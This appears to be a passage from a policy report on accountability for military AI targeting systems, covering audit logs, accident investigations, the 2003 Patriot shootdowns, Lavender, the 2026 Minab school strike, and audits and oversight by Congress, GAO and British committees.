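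*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect a machine's logs if the machine is captured. The machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, derives a new key from the old one and then erases the old one. An enemy who captures the machine gets only the current key, which can't be used to forge earlier entries.

A hash chain can prove that nobody changed the records after they were added, but not that the records were true. If an intelligence database lists a school as a barracks, the log will preserve that error. The chain also cannot reveal a record that the software never wrote. An analyst who phones the commander instead of using the system leaves no gap in the chain. Investigators can look for omissions by comparing logs kept by separate organisations. If a missile unit recorded nine launches and the targeting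 system recorded eight approvals, somebody has to explain why one launch has no recorded approval.

### Replay, storage and lost aircraft

An investigator who has the stored inputs and the same model version can run the decision again. An ordinary image classifier should give the same label, apart from tiny rounding differences. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the log must also include the full prompt, the settings and any documents the system looked up. Even then the answer may vary between runs, so an investigator could run the case 100 times and count how often each answer appears. If the system wrongly answers "hostile" in 97 runs, the mistake was predictable and testers had a good chance of catching it, but if it does so in only three, the crew encountered a rare failure.

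Replay also lets an investigator change one input at a time. For example, the investigator could delete the previous shift's note, "possible launch site", and run the case again to see whether the note had changed the answer. Replay is impossible if the supplier has retired the model version and nobody kept a copy.

Video takes up most of the storage. At 5 megabits per second, one camera produces 2.25 gigabytes an hour, so 20 drones flying around the clock would fill about 1.1 terabytes a day. If the same unit logs 10,000 detections a day at two kilobytes each, those entries add up to only 20 megabytes. A unit that cannot keep everything should save all the entries, the video around each detection, and a random sample of the remaining video. Without the sample, missed launchers would be impossible to investigate, because a miss produces no detection.

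In combat, the machine that holds the log may not come back. A crash-resistant recorder like those on airliners is no help to investigators if it is behind enemy lines, and a one-way attack drone destroys its own recorder on impact. The drone can radio short records home as it flies, but an enemy can jam the link or use it to find the drone. Records from the last seconds before impact are often both the most useful to investigators and the most likely to be missing. Designers can encrypt the onboard log with a public key and keep the matching private key at headquarters, so the drone can write entries that its captors cannot read.

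### Reporting a near miss

A log records what happened on the screen, but people often know things that no log contains, such as a shortcut the whole shift takes. Civil aviation learned to collect such knowledge after TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an approach clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

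The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which removes names and circulates the lessons. NASA cannot punish anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration can, but it agreed not to use the reports for enforcement. It also normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

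This separates learning from blame, which accountability often combines. Cranefield and Oren regard learning as part of accountability's broader purpose, but the prospect of sanctions can stop people from giving information. An analyst who expects to be punished for accepting 50 recommendations unchecked has little reason to mention it.

### Two investigations of one crash

The US Air Force handles the conflict by investigating serious accidents twice. A safety board normally investigates first, solely to prevent another accident. It can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the Air Force may not discipline them using what they say under that promise. A separate accident board then gathers evidence to inform the bereaved and the public, and for use in disciplinary decisions and legal claims.

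| Evidence | Safety board | Accident board |
|---|---|---|
| Wreckage, flight data, maintenance records | Collects them | Receives them |
| Confidential interviews | Conducts them | Cannot see them; must interview witnesses again without the promise |
| The safety board's analysis and recommendations | Writes them for those who can fix the problem | Cannot see them |
| Final report | Full version stays within the military | Goes to families and, usually, to the public |

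In *United States v. Weber Aircraft* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the Air Force could withhold confidential statements from a safety investigation. An injured pilot had sued the makers of his ejection equipment, and the makers wanted the statements. A federal statute also bars litigants from using an accident board's opinion about the cause as evidence of liability.

Parts of this arrangement would suit AI incidents well. Both boards could receive logs, model versions and test results as factual evidence, while an analyst could tell the safety board in confidence that nobody on the shift read the warnings. The Air Force can also extend its promise of confidentiality to contractors, which might persuade a supplier to discuss a failed test. But the supplier should not be able to make the test result itself secret by handing it over in confidence, because the accident board would then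 lose evidence it needs.

Targeting differs from flying in ways that limit the comparison. Analysts, unlike pilots, often never learn that they made a mistake, so voluntary reports would miss many errors. A targeting unit would also need automatic triggers, such as an inquiry whenever video taken after a strike contradicts the label. Aircrew accept confidentiality partly because they benefit from the lessons, but most victims of a mistaken strike are outsiders. A secret inquiry by the force that killed a truck driver will look like concealment to his family, so the factual investigation has to be compulsory and independent of the unit involved. The Air Force system is also meant for accidents, and a strike that hits its intended target would not normally count as one, even if the target was misidentified.

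### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation (radar-homing) missile. The battery's crew believed it was heading for them, got no reply when they queried its identity electronically, and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

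A British board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found several contributing causes:

- The Patriot's criteria for such missiles were broad enough to fit many weapons around the world, and the descending Tornado matched them.
- The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed without warning its crew.
- The battery lacked the codes for another identification mode.
- Its communications equipment had not arrived, so it had a poor link to the wider air picture.
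- Its crew had trained on generic threats, with little practice at spotting false alarms.

The board also thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the computer had falsely reported a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the Army had reacted to the first shootdown by keeping launchers on standby, so that a person would have to act before anything fired. When the false track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired. On this account, the crew's error was more that they misunderstood what their order would do than that they trusted a wrong label.

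Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery's radar that was tracking his aircraft, but nobody was hurt.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, summarised its review of the Patriot system. It judged the system a success against missiles but found that its operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control through changes to software, displays and training. It also noted that Patriot units had probably observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At a rate of one fatal error per million observations, three million observations would produce about three fatal errors.

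The Army changed its firing procedures during the war and the software afterwards. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the Army, was less satisfied with the training. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argued that routine drills do not give crews the real expertise they need to supervise such a system.

No court martial is publicly known to have followed either shootdown. That may be fair to the crews, who acted as the Army had trained them to. But the people who set the classification criteria and designed the training did not publicly answer for those decisions either, and the British board had no authority over Americans. The inquiries were much better at identifying causes than at holding anyone accountable. The Patriot's criteria were also written rules that an engineer could read, an advantage that investigators of modern AI may lack.

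### Lavender

The claim that Israeli officers spent 20 seconds on each target comes from an April 2024 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and on the Hebrew site Local Call. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They described Lavender as an AI system that rated how likely people were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people at one point.

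According to these officers, the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 percent of them correct. Sources also said that the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks of the war. A separate system, Habsora or "the Gospel", recommended buildings as targets. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026), a paper for a European policy institute, cites reporting that the buildings included the homes of junior operatives.

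The Israeli military replied that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether somebody is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces may attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the requirements of international law.

If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list of 37,000 people, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of them. Checking every name for 20 seconds would take one officer just over 200 hours. Both figures are illustrations, because the sources did not say that officers checked or attacked everyone on the list.

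The two sides disagree partly about wording, since a database that ranks people could fit either description. They also disagree about whether analysts actually made independent checks, which an audit log showing when each file was opened and closed could largely settle. No outside body is known to have seen such a log, so the claims still rest on detailed and consistent testimony from anonymous insiders. The reply is a statement of policy, and even proof that the policy existed would not show that officers followed it.

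### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead, most of them children.

President Trump blamed Iran for the incident, but the American military would not endorse that claim, The Intercept (2026) reported. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March. On 10 March, a White House spokesperson confirmed that the Pentagon would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Airwars does not count this testimony as an official admission of causing civilian harm.

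The delay occurred even though the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit, according to an American official who spoke to the Associated Press (2026). In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) described pressure from Congress for the results. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold them until after the November elections. As of early December, no release was known.

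A UN fact-finding mission concluded that an American airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, 123 of them children. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of attacking a civilian object. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require. The mission asked to visit the site but did not get permission, according to The Jerusalem Post.

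**Press reports.** Everything public about the cause comes from journalists, mostly through unnamed sources. Human Rights Watch (2026) summarised a New York Times account of the preliminary inquiry, in which Central Command officers created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base of the Revolutionary Guards. Later reports added missed chances to catch the error:

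- An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen and the relevant systems did not share data, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder.
- The platform for developing targets displayed repeated warnings that the intelligence was old, and officials bypassed them for "expediency". Three sources told CNN this, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
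- The Maven Smart System then recommended the site for attack on the first day, and some Central Command staff put too much confidence in its recommendations. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes this to Bloomberg's sources.

Accounts differ most over AI's role. Küsters and Conradie wrote in April that it appeared "increasingly certain" that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, had identified the school as a target. They cite a newsletter post and a Guardian article whose headline suggests that AI was wrongly blamed. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, though it works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed the people who built the target lists before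 the war, and suggests that AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake.

Most of these accounts are consistent with each other. People failed to correct a database, and software turned its contents into recommendations faster than people checked them. EconoTimes, again citing Bloomberg, says that Maven cut hours of work on target lists to minutes. The claim that Claude chose the school has the weakest support. The best-supported claim is that the data were out of date, because several news organisations reported it separately, though they may have shared some sources.

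The Pentagon's investigators may already hold records that would resolve much of the disagreement.

| Open question | Record that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Did Maven put the school forward, or did planners take it from an older list? | The system's outputs, with versions and times |
| Did warnings about old data appear on the screen? | The record of what the system displayed |
| Who bypassed them, and why? | The override entries |
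| Why did the analyst's note not reach the planners? | The edit history of each database |
| Was the building in use as a school? | None of the logs; this needs satellite images, witnesses or local records |

The override entries could also matter legally. Just Security treats the nearby naval buildings as a lawful target and the status of the school building as the main factual dispute. An honest mistake about a building is much harder to excuse if a screen kept warning that the data were old than if nobody had reason to doubt them.

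Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and the software company Palantir have already made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. The system can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still cannot correct the official databases. If CNN's sources are right, more flags will not be enough, because officials bypassed the flags they had. Requiring anyone who dismisses a flag to enter their name and a reason would take a few seconds per target.

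In effect, the Pentagon has begun to draw lessons from the strike before giving an account of it. The Air Force also has its safety board investigate first, but a second board then reports to families and the public.

Responsibility for another strike on the same day is still disputed. Missiles hit a sports hall in Lamerd, also in southern Iran, while a women's volleyball team was using it, and killed at least 21 people. Central Command denied responsibility and blamed Iran, but The New York Times and BBC Verify identified the weapon as an American Precision Strike Missile. No public evidence links the Lamerd strike to AI.

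### The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme

Only a few years earlier, the United States had built a system for investigating such cases. In August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children, after its operators mistook an aid worker's car carrying containers of water for a bomber's. Central Command admitted the mistake 19 days later. An Air Force inquiry found errors and confirmation bias but no violation of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

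The Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response plan followed in 2022. Before an attack, specialists would map where civilians were and analyse the risks to them. Afterwards, staff would collect reports of civilian harm from any source, including outside groups, and assess whether American forces had "more likely than not" caused it. Commanders could then order a full investigation, acknowledge the harm or offer payment. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would share the lessons.

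Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. Some of these officials may have been defending their own work, and their claim can't be tested. But it fits Bloomberg's report that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the Minab site before the strike. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

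Wes Bryant, who advised the Center on targeting until 2025, told The Intercept that forces commonly rely on outdated imagery, but that an image is only the start of a targeter's work. He called the strike a failure of basic targeting doctrine. If he is right, ordinary checks should have caught the error even without the programme.

Evidence about AI's overall effect on civilian harm is limited. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation of Maven's early use in Somalia, found no evidence that the software had reduced harm to civilians. According to its headline, harm increased. But the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Maven began, so comparing harm before and after cannot isolate the software's effect.

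Commanders can still investigate individual strikes, as the Minab inquiry shows. Congress also wrote the Center into law in December 2022, so ending the programme did not by itself remove the legal duty to maintain the Center. But the department has lost a standing staff, outside the unit that carried out the strike, to receive complaints and compare cases. Staff who see every case are better placed to notice that the same database has caused three mistakes in different places, and to warn the next unit that uses it, than a commander who investigates one school and may find only one old entry.

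## Audit and oversight by outside bodies

The Pentagon holds the evidence about the Minab school strike and decides when to release it. A few people who had no part in the strike can ask for the same records because of their security clearances or their office. They sit on legislative committees or work for audit offices, inspectors general and courts. After the water-truck strike, such people could read the full test report and the audit log. The driver's family would probably never see either, so they would have to decide whether to trust the overseers.

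### Access, powers and delays

| American body | Access | Powers | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committees of Congress | Classified briefings and reports | Subpoenas, hearings, budgets, new laws | Days for a briefing, up to a year for a regular report |
| GAO | Most department records, including classified ones; the president can withhold some intelligence files | Published findings and recommendations; lawsuits to obtain records | Often a year or more |
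| DOD inspector general | Internal records, including classified ones; the secretary can block some inquiries | Subpoenas, recommendations, referrals to prosecutors | Several months to more than a year |
| Courts | Records relevant to a case that somebody has brought | Binding orders, damages | Months to many years |

Congress has the strongest powers, since it can refuse to fund a weapon or change the law. But it depends heavily on what the department tells it. Fortune (2026) relays a story from Jacob Glassman, a Pentagon official who asked a short-staffed team to use the department's AI tool, GenAI.mil, to write a report for Congress. The team told him it was their best report in five years. That may be true, but members of Congress cannot tell from a well-written report whether anybody checked its facts.

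The US Government Accountability Office works for Congress, so the defence secretary cannot dismiss its staff or stop its reports. It can sue for records, but in practice it relies on cooperation. It has sued only once, in 2002, over the vice president's energy task force, and lost.

The Pentagon's inspector general works inside the department and is easier to obstruct than an outside body. The defence secretary may stop an audit that involves operational plans or intelligence if national security requires it, but must then explain the decision to Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

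Courts can force both sides to produce evidence, but only if somebody has a right to sue. Anthropic had that right, and got a public ruling less than six months after the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. People harmed by strikes rarely get a court to consider their claims. In *Jaber v. United States* (2017), the families of two men killed in Yemen in 2012 asked a federal appeals court to declare the drone strike unlawful. The court held that judges may not review the decision to carry out such a strike. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required this result, but called congressional oversight "a joke" and asked who would check this power if judges did not.

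The US government can also withhold evidence from a court as a state secret. The Supreme Court accepted this in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after a bomber carrying secret equipment crashed and the widows of three men killed in the crash asked for the accident report. The justices ruled without reading it. The report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance and revealed little about the equipment.

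### GAO's review of Responsible AI

GAO's October 2026 report (GAO-27-107837), which a Senate committee requested in 2024, shows what a public audit of military AI can and cannot find out. GAO surveyed ten parts of the US defence department and asked each about one AI use. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten: the five military services, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command.

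The questions concerned six "tenets" of Responsible AI, which the deputy secretary set out in a 2021 memo and which include oversight and monitoring. NPR and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) give the main answers:

| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |
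| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some; four had not |
| Requirements aligned with the tenets | Four said there were none |

All ten had also taken at least one step to apply the tenet on governance. The answer about risks is easy to misread, because a team that identified risks may simply have looked harder than one that did not. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because if nobody monitors a truck detector after deployment, its error rate could double when the enemy repaints its launchers, and the analysts would still trust the old figure.

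Some of the poor answers have innocent explanations. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage. She also pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal instruction, so the four projects without matching requirements may not have broken any rule.

GAO warns that its results do not generalise to the whole department. Even if it had drawn the ten cases at random, a finding of four in ten would give a 95 percent confidence interval of 12 to 74 percent for all projects. The survey also relied on what officials said about their own projects. It covered procedures, so it cannot show how often any of the ten systems makes errors.

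The findings about the department as a whole are better supported, because they come from its own records and from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which oversees AI across the department. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts in the 2022 plan for Responsible AI were unfinished. The division in charge of Responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. GAO reports that this reorganisation had already moved the CDAO down a level, from reporting to the deputy secretary to reporting to an under secretary.

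A council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny reports that during the gap, four components ran into problems that they thought collaboration would have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble finding out what others did while it was building its own governance system. The council still has no charter, and GAO thinks it could stop meeting again.

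The survey also found two practical obstacles that would not appear in a policy document. The Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much of the riskiest work presumably takes place. The Air Force said that it had too little information about the data and algorithms in suppliers' proprietary models.

GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. DOD agreed to both in an email. Neither change had happened by 22 October, but that was only eight days after publication.

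The age of the evidence is a bigger weakness. GAO worked on the review for two years, and the survey answers were 14 months old when it published them. In the meantime, the department had changed what it means by Responsible AI in the January 2026 strategy. Auditors working this slowly can find chronic understaffing in an office but will not catch a faulty software update.

### The inspector general and the missing inventory

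The Pentagon's inspector general had found similar problems two years earlier. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) reported that a directive defining the office's role, due in June 2022, was still a draft in June 2024. Officials told the evaluators that the lack of policy had caused confusion about who was responsible for what. The evaluators had meant to examine the AI the office buys as well as its policies, but because the policies were so late, they left the purchases for a possible future review.

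The DoD Inspector General worried mainly that the department might miss the benefits of AI, and less that AI might hurt somebody. The office made two recommendations. It closed the first, on an overdue plan for carrying out the department's AI strategy, before publishing its report because the CDAO had produced the plan. It marked the second, on the directive and a related instruction, as "resolved", which can mean just that managers have proposed a remedy, while "closed" means that the inspectors have verified it. GAO's 2026 report cites a finished directive, so the department did at least part of what the inspectors asked.

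Auditors also need to know which systems exist. Most federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses, but DOD is exempt, according to a GAO review of generative AI. CDAO officials told GAO that the reported total of 378 uses was probably too low. A total also does not show whether truck-finding software is included or how many uses help to select targets. In 2022 GAO found that DOD's inventory left out classified activities.

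Auditors need a complete list of the department's AI systems to choose a fair sample. Without one, they may miss the system that most needs an audit. Publishing the full list could show an enemy which sensors to deceive, but this is no reason to withhold it from auditors with clearances. The department could keep a complete classified inventory for them and publish only the number of systems in each category, such as targeting, logistics and office work.

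### What Congress already receives

Congress has written several duties to report into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence law. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, trace how they have built up:

- Since the act for fiscal 2024, DOD has had to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09.
- The act for fiscal 2025 requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that DOD approves and deploys.
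- The act for fiscal 2026 made the 30-day notice of waivers from the directive's reviews a legal duty. The notice must be unclassified, but it may have a classified annex.

So if the department did revise the directive in autumn 2026 without publishing the new text, members of these committees should know about it even though the public does not.

The duties have gaps. DOD does not have to notify anyone again if a waiver lasts longer than expected, and Basumallik and colleagues suggest requiring an update. The fiscal 2026 act also requires DOD to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but a system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, so a detector used by 40 analysts would not qualify even if many strikes depended on it.

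Outsiders cannot always tell whether an agency has met a legal deadline. The same act required DOD to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by April 2026, but at the end of June no public document showed whether the committee existed. Senator Jim Banks had already asked for a briefing on it in March. Congress often enforces such duties this way, through one member who takes an interest and keeps asking.

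### The Senate's 2026 proposals

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved much more detailed rules for autonomous weapons and military AI as part of its draft defence act for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would have to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, which investigators would need after a mistaken strike. The draft would put the directive's review process into law, create a repository for failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

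The draft that contained these rules also supported the use of AI, urging the department to "maximize uses" of it. The committee's Republican majority accepted text that came largely from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The draft also included parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly's bill aimed to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The committee left out a ban on AI targeting nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

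The draft gave the Pentagon's test office the job of checking that systems work against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, also found important gaps in Congress's proposals for protecting civilians.

The House draft was looser. It gave the department a year to update its policy and required procedures to identify the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and end each use of force. Identifying them would help an investigator know whom to question first.

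Putting such rules into law matters more than it did a few years ago. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, notes that the January 2026 strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless they come from a statute. The board could therefore set aside a testing rule that exists only in a memo.

None of the Senate's rules had become law by 8 December 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the whole act and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate versions still differed. Both chambers have to pass the same text and the president has to sign it. Negotiators can drop or rewrite a committee's proposals, so the Pentagon may not have to follow the rules in the June draft.

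### Parliamentary scrutiny in Britain

British parliamentary committees can question ministers and officials but have less power to make the Ministry of Defence hand over secrets. *Proceed with Caution*, a House of Lords committee's December 2023 report on AI in weapons, asked the government to give Parliament enough information to scrutinise its policy and warned against using secrecy to avoid accountability. The National Audit Office has a legal right to the ministry's records, but it mainly examines spending and management.

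The Intelligence and Security Committee is the closest British equivalent to the cleared committees of Congress. Parliament appoints its members from the prime minister's nominees, and they see secret material from the intelligence agencies and parts of the defence ministry. The committee's remit does not cover weapons in general.

One of its inquiries shows how much effective oversight depends on access to documents. In August 2015 a Royal Air Force drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria. The committee reviewed the intelligence and agreed that Khan had posed a serious threat, but the government refused to show it key documents that ministers had used in their decision. In *UK Lethal Drone Strikes in Syria*, published 20 months after the strike, the committee said that without those documents it could not be sure it had considered all the facts.

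The prime minister also influences when the committee's reports become public. Its report on Russia reached Downing Street in October 2019 but did not come out until July 2020, after a general election.

### Trusting a secret verdict

When an overseer with a security clearance declares a targeting system acceptable, citizens cannot check the evidence, but they can ask how often the overseer objects. Suppose a citizen thinks that half of all military AI programmes are sound. If an overseer approves 90 percent of sound programmes and 30 percent of unsound ones, its approval should raise the citizen's confidence in a programme from 50 to 75 percent. If a second overseer sees the same files but approves 95 percent of sound programmes and 90 percent of unsound ones, its approval should raise confidence only to about 51 percent.

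Secret oversight can also damage trust when overseers know about a problem and cannot say so. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, in a public hearing whether the National Security Agency collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was wrong, but secrecy rules kept him from correcting it. Three months later, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the agency was collecting phone records. Committees and a secret court had overseen the programme for years, but in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it.

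Cleared oversight still has value, because a cleared inspector can have the independence, time and experience that Onora O'Neill wants in a judge. But citizens also need something they can check. Without revealing how any weapon works, overseers could publish how many systems they examined, whether they received every document they asked for, how often they objected and how the department responded. The British committee's admission that it had not seen everything was useful because it helped readers judge how much weight to put on the rest of the report.

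### Whether audits change practice

An agency's agreement with an audit is weak evidence of change. In 2022 GAO recommended that DOD review its AI strategy regularly. In March 2024 the CDAO issued guidance that described a yearly review, and GAO counted the recommendation as carried out. The audit clearly had an effect, but it was limited to guidance on when to revise the strategy. A recommendation to define the department's AI workforce has moved more slowly. DOD expected to finish by March 2027, more than three years after GAO made the recommendation, and GAO had received no further information by September 2025.

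Better evidence would be actions that burden the department, such as filling a post, delaying a launch, or withdrawing a detector from towns because an auditor found no tests of it there. Fewer mistakes would be the best evidence, but a fall after an audit might have another cause, such as a better camera.

Benjamin Olken tested the effect of audits in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), an experiment on road building in more than 600 Indonesian villages. He told randomly chosen villages that government auditors would definitely examine their project, when the usual chance was about 4 percent. Engineers then dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate what the materials had cost. The share of spending that went missing was about 8 percentage points lower in the villages that expected an audit.

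Audits may do less to prevent targeting errors than to prevent gravel theft, because theft is deliberate and most targeting errors are not. But an armed force could run a similar trial. It could tell a random half of its targeting units that inspectors will check every recommendation they accept in the next three months, then have a separate team establish what the targets in both halves were. The force could keep the details classified and would need to publish only the share of wrong recommendations that each half accepted and the number of right ones it rejected, which would help show whether inspection had made units too cautious.

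## Disclosure to the public and to other states

An armed force could publish how often its units accept wrong recommendations from targeting software and keep everything else about the software secret. Most further disclosures would let citizens check something new, but some would also help an enemy, because a ministry cannot tell its public how a system performs without telling everyone else.

### What an armed force could publish

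Policies are the easiest thing to release, because an enemy gains little from knowing, for example, that two people must confirm each target. The United States publishes Directive 3000.09 and Britain publishes JSP 936, so citizens can object to the procedures in these documents or, if enough facts about a strike come out, check whether troops followed them. Detailed operating rules are more sensitive. If a drone turns back after losing its radio link for 30 seconds, an enemy who knows this can force it back by jamming the link for that long.

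If states published how many AI systems their militaries use and for what purposes, citizens could see how fast military AI is growing and where. If the number of targeting systems rose from 10 to 60 in a year, a journalist could ask whether the number of staff who test them had grown too. An enemy would learn the scale of the effort but not how to defeat any one system. States have released more sensitive figures. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025), a paper for a Canadian think tank, notes that some nuclear powers have disclosed how many delivery systems and roughly how many warheads they have. A category with a single entry might expose that system, but a ministry could merge small categories, as statistical offices do to protect individuals in census tables.

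Test summaries are harder to publish safely. Citizens would want to know who tested the truck-finding software, on how many cases and with what result. An average accuracy figure would barely help an enemy, but a breakdown of the results might. Suppose the software finds 95 percent of ordinary launchers but only 20 percent of those with a false water tank on the back. An enemy with 40 launchers who learned this could fit 40 false tanks and cut the expected number of detections from 38 to 8. Even a safety restriction can be risky to publish. If an enemy learns that the software is not cleared for use in towns, it has a reason to move its launchers into them, endangering residents.

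A ministry could disclose that its lawyers had conducted a legal review of a weapon, what questions they asked and what they concluded. Citizens could then check that a review took place and whether it covered, for example, software updates. An enemy might learn from the full text where lawyers had forbidden the weapon's use. Britain has published a description of how it reviews weapons but does not normally publish the reviews.

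Incident counts are easy to misread. A count needs the number of strikes beside it, because 12 mistaken strikes out of 400 is a much worse record than 12 out of 40,000. It also depends on how hard anyone looked for mistakes. If two units each make 20 mistakes, and one discovers 60 percent of its own while the other discovers 10 percent, they will report 12 and 2, and the more careful unit will look six times worse.

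A total published without a breakdown is also hard to check. In July 2016 the US director of national intelligence announced that 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities, from 2009 to 2015, had killed between 64 and 116 non-combatants. Estimates by outside groups ranged from about 200 to about 900. The announcement gave no dates or places for individual strikes, so outsiders could not tell which deaths were in dispute. President Trump ended the reporting requirement in 2019.

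Investigation reports give citizens the most to check. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Less than seven months later, US Central Command released a redacted investigation of more than 3,000 pages. Readers could follow how the crew mistook the hospital for another building, and the charity could compare the findings with its own. It still wanted an independent inquiry, which shows that a detailed account from the force responsible may not satisfy the victims. But the charity had far more detail to examine and dispute than the families in Minab, who are still waiting for the Pentagon's findings.

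### Process and capability

These options differ in whether they reveal a process or a capability. A process is how people make and check decisions, including who approves a system, which tests it must pass and how many complaints investigators have looked into. A capability is what the system can detect or do, and where it fails. Knowing about a process rarely helps an enemy hide a launcher, so a ministry can publish most facts about process immediately, but it needs to take more care with facts about capability.

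They do become less sensitive as software ages. But a new version trained on the same images may have the same weakness as the old one, so a ministry should not release the details just because it has retired a version. It should wait until testers have shown that the replacement no longer makes the mistake. A scheme for the truck-finding software might look like this:

| Who | When | What they receive |
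|---|---|---|
| Public | Before use, then every year | The software's purpose and rules; who tested and approved it; the number of strikes, how many of them somebody checked, and the errors found |
| Public | Within six months of a serious incident | What happened, who was harmed and which procedures failed, with a reason for each redaction |
| Public | Once a weakness no longer matters | Detailed test results for old versions |
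| Other states | When needed, through a private channel | Notice of malfunctions near a border; methods of testing and legal review |
| Cleared overseers | On request | Everything, including logs and current test results |

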